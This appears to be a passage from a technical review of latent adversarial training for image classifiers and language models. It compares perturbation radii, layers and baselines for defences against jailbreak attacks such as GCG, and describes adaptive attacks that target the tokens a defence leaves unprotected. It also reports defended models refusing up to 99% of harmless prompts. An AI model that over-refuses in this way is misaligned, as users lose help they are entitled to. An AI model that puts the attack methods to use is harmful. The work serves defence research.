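| Many examples with optimised tokens | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

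The perturbations made every attack in the table less successful than refusal training alone did, but they lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The last column adds perturbations of both the embeddings and the inner layers, so it doesn't show how much either contributed. The Llama-2 experiments do include a model trained with perturbed embeddings alone. It answered 94.4% of harmless requests, compared with 96.2% when training also perturbed the inner layers and 97.6% for the original model. The difference between the two trained models is within the variation between runs.

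In other tasks, the effect of feature perturbations on general ability depended on the method to which Sheshadri and colleagues added them. They tried to make a model forget potentially dangerous biology, and measured this with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. With gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, adding feature perturbations lowered the biology score from 37.4% to 26.9%. The score on AGIEval, a test of general ability, rose from 30.2% to 32.1%. With another method, RMU, the perturbations lowered the AGIEval score from 35.8% to 33.7%. The original model scored 39.5% on AGIEval, so most of the loss came from the forgetting methods. Further training also undid much of the forgetting. After up to 20 training steps on the same two examples, models trained without feature perturbations had recovered 74.7% of the lost performance on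 average, and those trained with them 59.9%.

Tests of knowledge can miss a serious loss of helpfulness. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts that look harmful but aren't, including medical questions and requests for fiction. The original model refused 53% of them. After targeted latent adversarial training it refused 99%, even though Merzouk and colleagues had stopped training when general ability began to decline. MMLU can't reveal this because its questions give a model no reason to refuse.

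This result comes from a very different test than the 99.8% of harmless requests answered in the table, which may explain why the two seem to conflict. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of harmful ones, and they detected refusals by looking for stock phrases. Merzouk and colleagues used prompts that well-known models wrongly refuse, and a language model judged the answers. They also counted answers that declined the question but offered an alternative. The models and training runs differed as well. Neither figure shows how much latent adversarial training affects responses to harmless requests in general, and a model that answers nearly all easy harmless requests may still refuse many borderline ones.

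Merzouk and colleagues' own method trains on personality statements instead of harmful requests. In the main version, the model has to disagree with statements such as "I insult people" while the attack pushes it to agree. The loss has no term for ordinary performance, so they limited the damage by stopping after 30 training steps, when general ability began to fall. The trained model refused 66% of the harmless prompts, 13 points more than the original model but far below the 99% after targeted training on harmful requests. Attack success was near zero. The number of training steps is therefore another way to control the trade-off, separate from the radius and the loss weights.

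Accuracy can also fall on one test and not on another. On Mistral-7B, eight steps of the same method reduced the success rate of direct harmful requests from 79% to 33%. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at 61%, but accuracy on Lambada, which measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, fell from 68% to 59%.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compared latent adversarial training with their own defence, which shifts selected features while the model runs. They measured utility by averaging scores for MMLU, instruction following and fluency. On Llama-3.1-8B the two methods were about equally safe, but theirs preserved much more utility. On the other three models, latent adversarial training reached the highest safety. Users can adjust the strength of the feature-shifting defence without retraining the model, whereas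 the balance between safety and utility in an adversarially trained model is fixed.

### What the sweeps found

The settings in recent work differ widely.

| Source | Model | Perturbed places | $\ell_2$ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | layer 4 | 1.0 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B | layer 8 | 1.5 |
| He and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | layer 4 | 0.5 |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | embeddings, layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 | 6 |
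| Assogba and colleagues | four models | embeddings, layers 8, 16 and 24 | 6.0 |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | Ministral-8B | layers 7, 16, 25 and 32 | 2.0 |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | gemma-2-9b | layers 8, 19, 29 and 38 | 2.0 |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | OLMo-2-7B | layers 6, 14, 22 and 29 | 2.0 |

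He and colleagues chose the layer and the radius together. They turned language models into classifiers, so clean and robust accuracy mean nearly the same as they do for images. The main task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative, and the attack added ten tokens to the end of the review. The next table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under GCG. Robust accuracy here is clean accuracy minus the attack's success rate, the share of examples that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it.

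| Model | No defence | Perturbed embeddings, radius 0.05 | Perturbed inner layer, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 / 1 | 98 / 90 | 95 / 93 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 100 / 1 | 97 / 62 | 95 / 85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97 / 0 | 98 / 79 | 96 / 82 |

Perturbing an inner layer gave higher robust accuracy than perturbing the embeddings on all three models. Clean accuracy was two or three points lower, but with 100 examples per test, that difference could be chance. The two methods also differed in training. The inner-layer version updated every weight and multiplied the loss on perturbed examples by 1, while the embedding version trained a small set of added weights and multiplied that loss by 0.5. The 23-point gap in robust accuracy on Qwen is large, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of it came from the layer or the radius.

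He and colleagues report only the best combination of layer and radius for each model, so we can't tell how much better it was than nearby settings. A different layer with a suitably larger or smaller radius might have done almost as well. The three best combinations also don't show how the radius should vary with depth, because both layer and radius change between Qwen and the other two models.

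The choice of layer also depends on the task, since a layer that works well for one may work badly for another, even in the same model. He and colleagues developed a second defence, which needs less computation because it leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to the features. When they applied it to Pythia, they perturbed layer 4 for film reviews, layer 12 for spam detection and layer 18 for checking passwords.

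This defence used smaller radii, such as 0.5 instead of 1.0 for Llama, but its perturbations may not have been smaller. Its attack takes sign steps, which normally go with an $\ell_\infty$ limit, and He and colleagues don't state the norm in the settings. If each of Llama's 4,096 features per token could change by 0.5, the perturbation of one token could have an $\ell_2$ length of $0.5\sqrt{4096}=32$.

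The inputs in the password task were only 12 to 20 tokens long, so ten extra tokens were a large change. Full latent adversarial training kept clean accuracy at 100%, but the attack succeeded on 88% of examples. R2D2, which trains on altered text, reduced the attack's success rate to 4%. Perturbing the features of existing tokens was evidently a poor substitute for adding new ones.

Merzouk and colleagues varied the place and the radius of the perturbation separately on Qwen3-8B. When they perturbed one place at a time, perturbing layers 8 to 16 reduced attack success most, and perturbing the embeddings or final layers was much less effective. Casper and colleagues and He and colleagues also preferred early or middle layers, although the best layer differs. A perturbation near the output leaves the model few layers in which to learn to correct it. Perturbing all five places reached the same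 attack success in fewer steps than perturbing any single layer.

A larger radius always reduced attack success, but the benefit was much smaller beyond 1. Merzouk and colleagues chose 6 and argue that results on such a plateau don't depend on the exact value. This holds for attack success, but they don't report how general ability or refusals of harmless prompts changed with the radius. If a radius of 1 gives nearly the same protection, it could be the better choice because the model has to withstand smaller perturbations. They also used 6 for Llama-3 and Mistral without further tuning, which shows that the method can work on other models but not that 6 is the best radius for them.

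### Why one radius means different things at different layers

In a transformer, the type of network behind these models, each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If $u_l$ is the output of layer $l$, then

$$h_l=h_{l-1}+u_l$$

The features can therefore grow with depth. For example, if a token's embedding has length 1 and every layer adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to the current features, their length after layer $l$ is $\sqrt{1+4l}$ by Pythagoras's theorem. I invented these numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, and features in real models needn't grow this way. The table compares radii of 6 and 2, assuming that the limit applies to each token separately.

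| Perturbed place | Length of the features | Radius 6, relative to that length | Radius 2, relative to that length | Radius for a 25% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 1.0 | 600% | 200% | 0.25 |
| Layer 8 | 5.7 | 104% | 35% | 1.4 |
| Layer 16 | 8.1 | 74% | 25% | 2.0 |
| Layer 24 | 9.8 | 61% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Layer 30 | 11.0 | 55% | 18% | 2.8 |

A radius of 6 at the embeddings would let the attack replace the token with something else. At layer 30, the same radius could turn the features by at most 33 degrees. Keeping the relative change at 25% would require a radius eleven times as large at layer 30 as at the embeddings.

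The size of the perturbation relative to the features matters because many language models, including Llama, normalise the features before each layer uses them. Doubling both the features and the perturbation leaves the normalised input to the next layer almost unchanged. The direction of the perturbation also matters.

With normalisation, training can also weaken the effect of a fixed-radius perturbation by enlarging the features, as in image classifiers. A KL penalty on the model's predictions wouldn't prevent this, because the predictions would hardly change. None of these papers shows that this happens in practice, but one could check by recording the length of the features during training.

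How far a radius lets each token move also depends on how many tokens it covers. He and colleagues perturb the last 20 tokens, and their formula limits the length of the whole perturbation. If a radius of 1.0 is spread evenly, each token moves by $1/\sqrt{20}\approx0.22$. If the limit applied to each token separately, each could move by 1.0, and the whole perturbation could be about 4.5 long. Radii of 1.0 and 6 in different papers may therefore allow per-token perturbations that differ by more or less than a factor of six, even at the same layer.

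The attack also has to be able to reach the limit. He and colleagues used eight steps, each a fifth of the radius, which together can cover 1.6 times the radius. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* gives a radius of 2.0, eight steps and a learning rate of 0.001. Suppose the attack starts from zero and uses Adam, a common optimiser that initially changes each number by about the learning rate at every step. Each feature could then move by about 0.008, and a token with 4,096 features by about $0.008\sqrt{4096}\approx0.5$. A limit of 2.0 per token would never take effect, so the learning rate and number of steps would set the budget instead.

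### Attempts to match the budget to the features

Because features differ in scale, Casper and colleagues tried a normalised distance as well as the ordinary one, but found no clear difference in the results. This doesn't settle whether layers need separate budgets. They perturbed only one layer in each run and tried several radii, so they could already find a radius that suited that layer's overall scale. A single radius used at several layers can't correct for the differences in scale between them. They also acknowledged that the size of a feature perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose "in a principled way".

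Sheshadri and colleagues tried another form of rescaling when training a model to forget the Harry Potter books. They limited the perturbation in a whitened space, where the features have the same variance in every direction, and then converted it back to the original features. The same radius therefore allows larger changes in directions where the original features vary more. Their main experiments used ordinary $\ell_2$ limits.

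*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* bases each budget on the average size of the features, which is closer to setting a budget for each layer. But it perturbs only the inputs of a small classifier, not several layers of a language model, and only for malicious examples. A similar rule for layers would need little extra computation, because every forward pass already produces the features to be measured.

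None of these language-model methods adjusts a separate radius for each layer during training, though such a method may exist elsewhere. The three that apply a radius at several depths use the same one at each. FedProphet's rule wouldn't transfer directly to a chatbot, because it compares a single clean accuracy with a single robust accuracy. In Merzouk and colleagues' experiments, a rule based only on MMLU and attack success would have missed a model that refused 99% of harmless prompts.

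## How to tell a better trade-off from a different point on the same curve

A method that raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy may be no better than the method it replaces, because training the old method with a slightly larger input budget usually has the same effect. To show an improvement, a researcher has to compare the new method with all the combinations of clean and robust accuracy that the old one can reach.

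### Comparing curves instead of points

Suppose a laboratory tests all its networks at 8/255 but varies the input budget in training. These results are invented.

| Training attacks | Input budget in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 6/255 | 87.0 | 42.0 |
| Input only | 8/255 | 84.0 | 48.0 |
| Input only | 9/255 | 82.0 | 51.0 |
| Input only | 10/255 | 79.5 | 52.5 |
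| Input and features | 8/255 | 82.0 | 51.0 |

With an input budget of 8/255, adding feature perturbations raises robust accuracy by 3 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2. Training with input perturbations alone at 9/255 gives exactly the same two accuracies, but a paper that reported only the two networks trained at 8/255 wouldn't show this. Using the same input budget for both networks doesn't make the comparison fair, because the feature perturbations make the training attack stronger.

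Now suppose that the feature method reached 83% clean accuracy and 51% robust accuracy instead. No single baseline network has that clean accuracy, but a coin flip for each image could decide whether the network trained at 8/255 or the one trained at 9/255 classifies it. Clean accuracy would average 83%, and robust accuracy would average at least 49.5%, even against an attacker who knew both networks. Changing the odds would give the other points on the straight line between the two baseline results. The feature method would beat that line by 1.5 points of robust accuracy, which is a real improvement if it is larger than the variation between runs.

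The new method also needs its own curve, because the two methods' curves can cross. If they do, one method is better for a designer who wants high clean accuracy and the other for one who wants high robustness.

Li and colleagues compared APART with other methods this way, training each at several budgets from 2/255 to 10/255 and plotting clean against robust accuracy. APART's points lay above and to the right of the others. But the plot covers all of APART, including its learned starting perturbations. They tested the inner perturbations separately at only one budget, where removing them raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. A larger input budget might have had the same effect as the inner perturbations. The experiment that switches off FedProphet's budget adjustment leaves the same question open.

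### Baselines that a layer-wise method should beat

The simplest baseline is a sweep of the input budget, and omitting it can lead to wrong conclusions. Several earlier papers concluded that adversarial training doesn't help against common corruptions, but they had tested published robust networks without adjusting the budget. Kireev and colleagues found that training at 8/255 gave 73.8% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, slightly less than the 74.5% from ordinary training. Reducing the budget to 1/255 raised accuracy to 82.7%, a gain of about nine points from changing the budget alone.

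Kireev and colleagues therefore searched over the main setting of nearly every method they compared. If the best value lay at the end of the range, they generally extended the range and searched again. Without this step, a search could stop before reaching the baseline's best setting.

A second baseline varies the weight of the loss on attacked images:

$$(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+w\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

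At $w=0$ this is ordinary training, and at $w=1$ it is plain adversarial training. Attacking only a share of each batch has much the same effect as changing $w$. Kireev and colleagues tried shares of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Mixing in clean images didn't improve accuracy on corrupted images, which was about the same at 75% and 100% and lower at the smaller shares. Robust accuracy under attack may behave differently. In the TRADES experiments, adjusting the weight changed both clean and robust accuracy considerably while the budget stayed fixed.

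The cheapest baseline averages the weights of a clean network and a robust one:

$$\theta_t=(1-t)\,\theta_{\mathrm{clean}}+t\,\theta_{\mathrm{robust}}$$

Nine values of $t$ between 0 and 1 give nine more networks to test without further training. But interpolation works only if the two networks use their units in compatible ways. For example, a network with two hidden units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, that outputs the first minus the second computes $x$. A second network with the units in the opposite order, and the signs of the output weights swapped to match, also computes $x$. Averaging the two networks' weights gives a network whose output is always zero. Starting the robust network from the clean one's weights makes this problem less likely. None of the studies of RLAT, SLAT, APART, FedProphet or language-model classifiers considered here includes interpolation as a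 baseline.

A baseline also has to work properly in the new experiment. Park and Lee used published settings for all their baselines except GradAlign, which collapsed with its published weight of 0.2. They tried five weights and chose 1.0. Other single-step baselines also collapsed on some datasets, but Park and Lee report no similar search for them, so better settings might have narrowed SLAT's lead. In their work on language-model classifiers, He and colleagues ran R2D2 for four to seven rounds, depending on the model and the available computing power, and they acknowledge that more rounds might have improved it.

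### Weak attacks and misleading gradients

A weak attack overstates the robustness of every method, but by different amounts. In Tang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 with balanced devices, replacing 20-step PGD with AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the jointly trained network by 1.8 points. The drop was 6.2 points for FedDF-AT, which trains networks of different sizes and combines them by imitation, and 0.6 points for FedRolex-AT, in which each device trains part of the network. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every result therefore can't correct for a weak attack.

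The largest errors occur when the gradient gives the attack no useful direction, which can happen when the output scores are very large. Suppose a two-class classifier scores the correct label 5 higher than the wrong one. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is proportional to the probability of the wrong label, about 0.7%. If all scores are multiplied by 25, the difference becomes 125 and the probability falls to about $5\times10^{-55}$. This is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer rounds it to zero and PGD stops moving.

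Training with a fixed feature budget could produce this effect by accident. If the features grow and the last layer's weights don't shrink to compensate, the scores grow too. This is one reason to use AutoAttack.

Rounding a network's features to whole numbers has a similar effect. The gradient becomes zero almost everywhere, but a large enough change to the image still alters the output. Nonzero gradients can also be misleading because of sharp curvature, as in the collapse of single-step training, or random noise, as in Learn2Perturb.

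Park and Lee checked SLAT for sharp curvature as well as running AutoAttack. They attacked each image once with FGSM and once with a version that takes a small random step before computing the gradient. If the loss is smooth, the two attacked images should produce similar scores. The difference stayed small throughout SLAT training compared with FGSM training. This is good evidence against one kind of misleading gradient, and AutoAttack's random search, which uses no gradients, helps rule out others.

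The results from He and colleagues include a warning sign of this type. They tested two attacks on film reviews against Qwen-2.5-3B with their lighter defence, the learned correction to the features. The gradient-guided attack GCG succeeded on 26% of reviews, while adding random tokens succeeded on 38%. GCG should normally do better, because it uses gradients and tested up to 1,280 candidates per review (ten rounds of 128), while the random attack tested at most 500. He and colleagues suggest that the random tokens exploited a bias towards one of the two labels, which GCG didn't fully expose.

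The attack success rate for that model is therefore at least 38%. If we counted a review as broken when either attack succeeds, as AutoAttack does with images, the rate would be between 38% and 64%, depending on how many reviews both attacks broke.

### Attacks designed for feature-trained networks

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the particular defence. Standard attacks try to change the network's final output, but someone attacking a network trained on perturbed features knows which layers training perturbed and how far. The attacker can look for image changes that have a large effect at some other layer, or in a direction that the training perturbations rarely took. One such attack solves

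$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \big\langle h_l(x+\delta)-h_l(x),\,v\big\rangle$$

where $v$ points from the average features of the correct class towards those of another class. The attack needs gradients only through the first $l$ layers, so very large scores or distortions in the later layers can't hide them. After finding $\delta$, the attacker runs the whole network to see whether the label has changed, and repeats the search for other layers and classes.

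The feature-matching attack of Kumari and colleagues works on a similar principle, but they tried it only on their own networks. Networks trained at other layers or with other budgets need to be tested separately.

With language models, an attacker can also exploit which tokens the defence covers. The GCG attack succeeded in 61% of cases when He and colleagues' lighter method protected only the last token of a film review in Pythia-1.4B, and in 26% when it protected the last 20. GCG added ten tokens, so most of its changes lay outside the one-token window. He and colleagues call for stronger attacks that use knowledge of the protected tokens and the layer where the correction applies.

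Some checks reuse the same attack with different settings. Robust accuracy should fall to about the level of guessing as the test budget becomes very large, because the attacker can eventually turn every image grey. At a fixed budget, it shouldn't fall much further when PGD takes more steps or starts from more random points. If it does, the original attack was too weak. A network can pass these checks without being robust, but failing one is a good reason to distrust its reported robustness.

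### The cost of tuning

Five possible budgets for each of FedProphet's seven modules, counting the image budget as the first module's, give $5^7=78{,}125$ combinations. Kireev and colleagues needed 1.8 hours on one graphics processor to train a CIFAR-10 network with RLAT. At that speed, testing every combination would take 16 years.

A rule that sets all the budgets from one number reduces this to five runs, or nine hours. Varying one budget at a time while the others keep their usual values takes 29 runs, or about two days, but it can miss changes that work only in combination. An automatic adjustment needs one run if its settings are already suitable. Saving time is the strongest practical argument for a rule or an automatic adjustment, even if neither finds the best possible budgets.

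Because FedProphet trains modules in order, it also allows a smaller search than the full grid. A designer could train the first module with five budgets, keep the best version, and do the same for each later module. This means training 35 modules, which is roughly as much training as five complete networks. FedProphet reports a training time of about 26 hours for CIFAR-10 with balanced devices, so the search would take five or six days. However, it is hard to decide which version of an early module is best before the rest of the network exists. Five complete runs with different fixed values of $\alpha$, a comparison missing from the FedProphet experiments, would take about as long.

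Automatic methods also have settings, and a fair count of tuning effort includes the work of choosing them. FedProphet needs values for the initial $\alpha$, the size of each change to $\alpha$, the width of the accuracy band and the penalty weight $\mu$. APART needs $\lambda$ and a learning rate for the step sizes. Kireev and colleagues also tried constant budgets, inversely proportional ones and budgets based on the layers' normalisation statistics before settling on RLAT's rule. They report that their rule worked better but give no figures for the alternatives.

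Trying more settings also makes the best result look better by chance. Three CIFAR-10 runs of RLAT that differed only in their random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If 50 settings were equally good and their results varied by that amount, the best would on average score 0.45 points above the mean. The best of five would score 0.23 points above it. A new method with 50 trials would therefore gain nearly half a point over a baseline with one. Giving both methods the same number of trials removes most of this advantage. Choosing settings on separate validation data and then repeating the chosen run gives a fairer estimate of its accuracy.

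Repeated runs are especially important for single-step training. Across Park and Lee's runs of FGSM on Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, compared with 0.2 for SLAT. This spread suggests that some FGSM runs collapsed and others did not, so a single run could have made the method look either useless or reasonably good.

### Study designs

To isolate the effect of layer-wise budgets, a study has to compare separate budgets with a well-tuned common budget or scaling factor, keeping the perturbed layers, the loss and the training schedule the same. The table shows how closely five studies met these conditions. The table's entry for latent training of language models is He and colleagues' work on classifiers.

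| Study | Swept its baselines? | AutoAttack or a suitable equivalent? | Repeated runs? | Isolated the layer-wise budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAT, Kireev and colleagues | Yes, with few exceptions | No. Mainly tested corruptions, and used one of AutoAttack's four attacks for $\ell_2$ robustness | Three runs, for RLAT only | No. Tried other scaling rules but gives no figures for them |
| SLAT, Park and Lee | Only GradAlign's weight | Yes | Yes | Partly. Removed the inner perturbations and changed their layers, but always used a common step size |
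| APART, Li and colleagues | Yes, the training budget | No. Used 20-step PGD and the C&W attack | None reported | No. Removed the inner perturbations at one budget, without testing fixed step sizes |
| FedProphet, Tang and colleagues | No, used one input budget | Yes in the main comparison, but only 20-step PGD when testing the adjustment | None reported | Partly. Switched the adjustment on and off, without a tuned fixed factor |
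| Latent training of language models, He and colleagues | Partly. Swept layer and radius for latent training, but reports no sweep for training on perturbed embeddings | No. Used ten rounds of GCG and a random attack | None reported | No. Chose layer and radius together |
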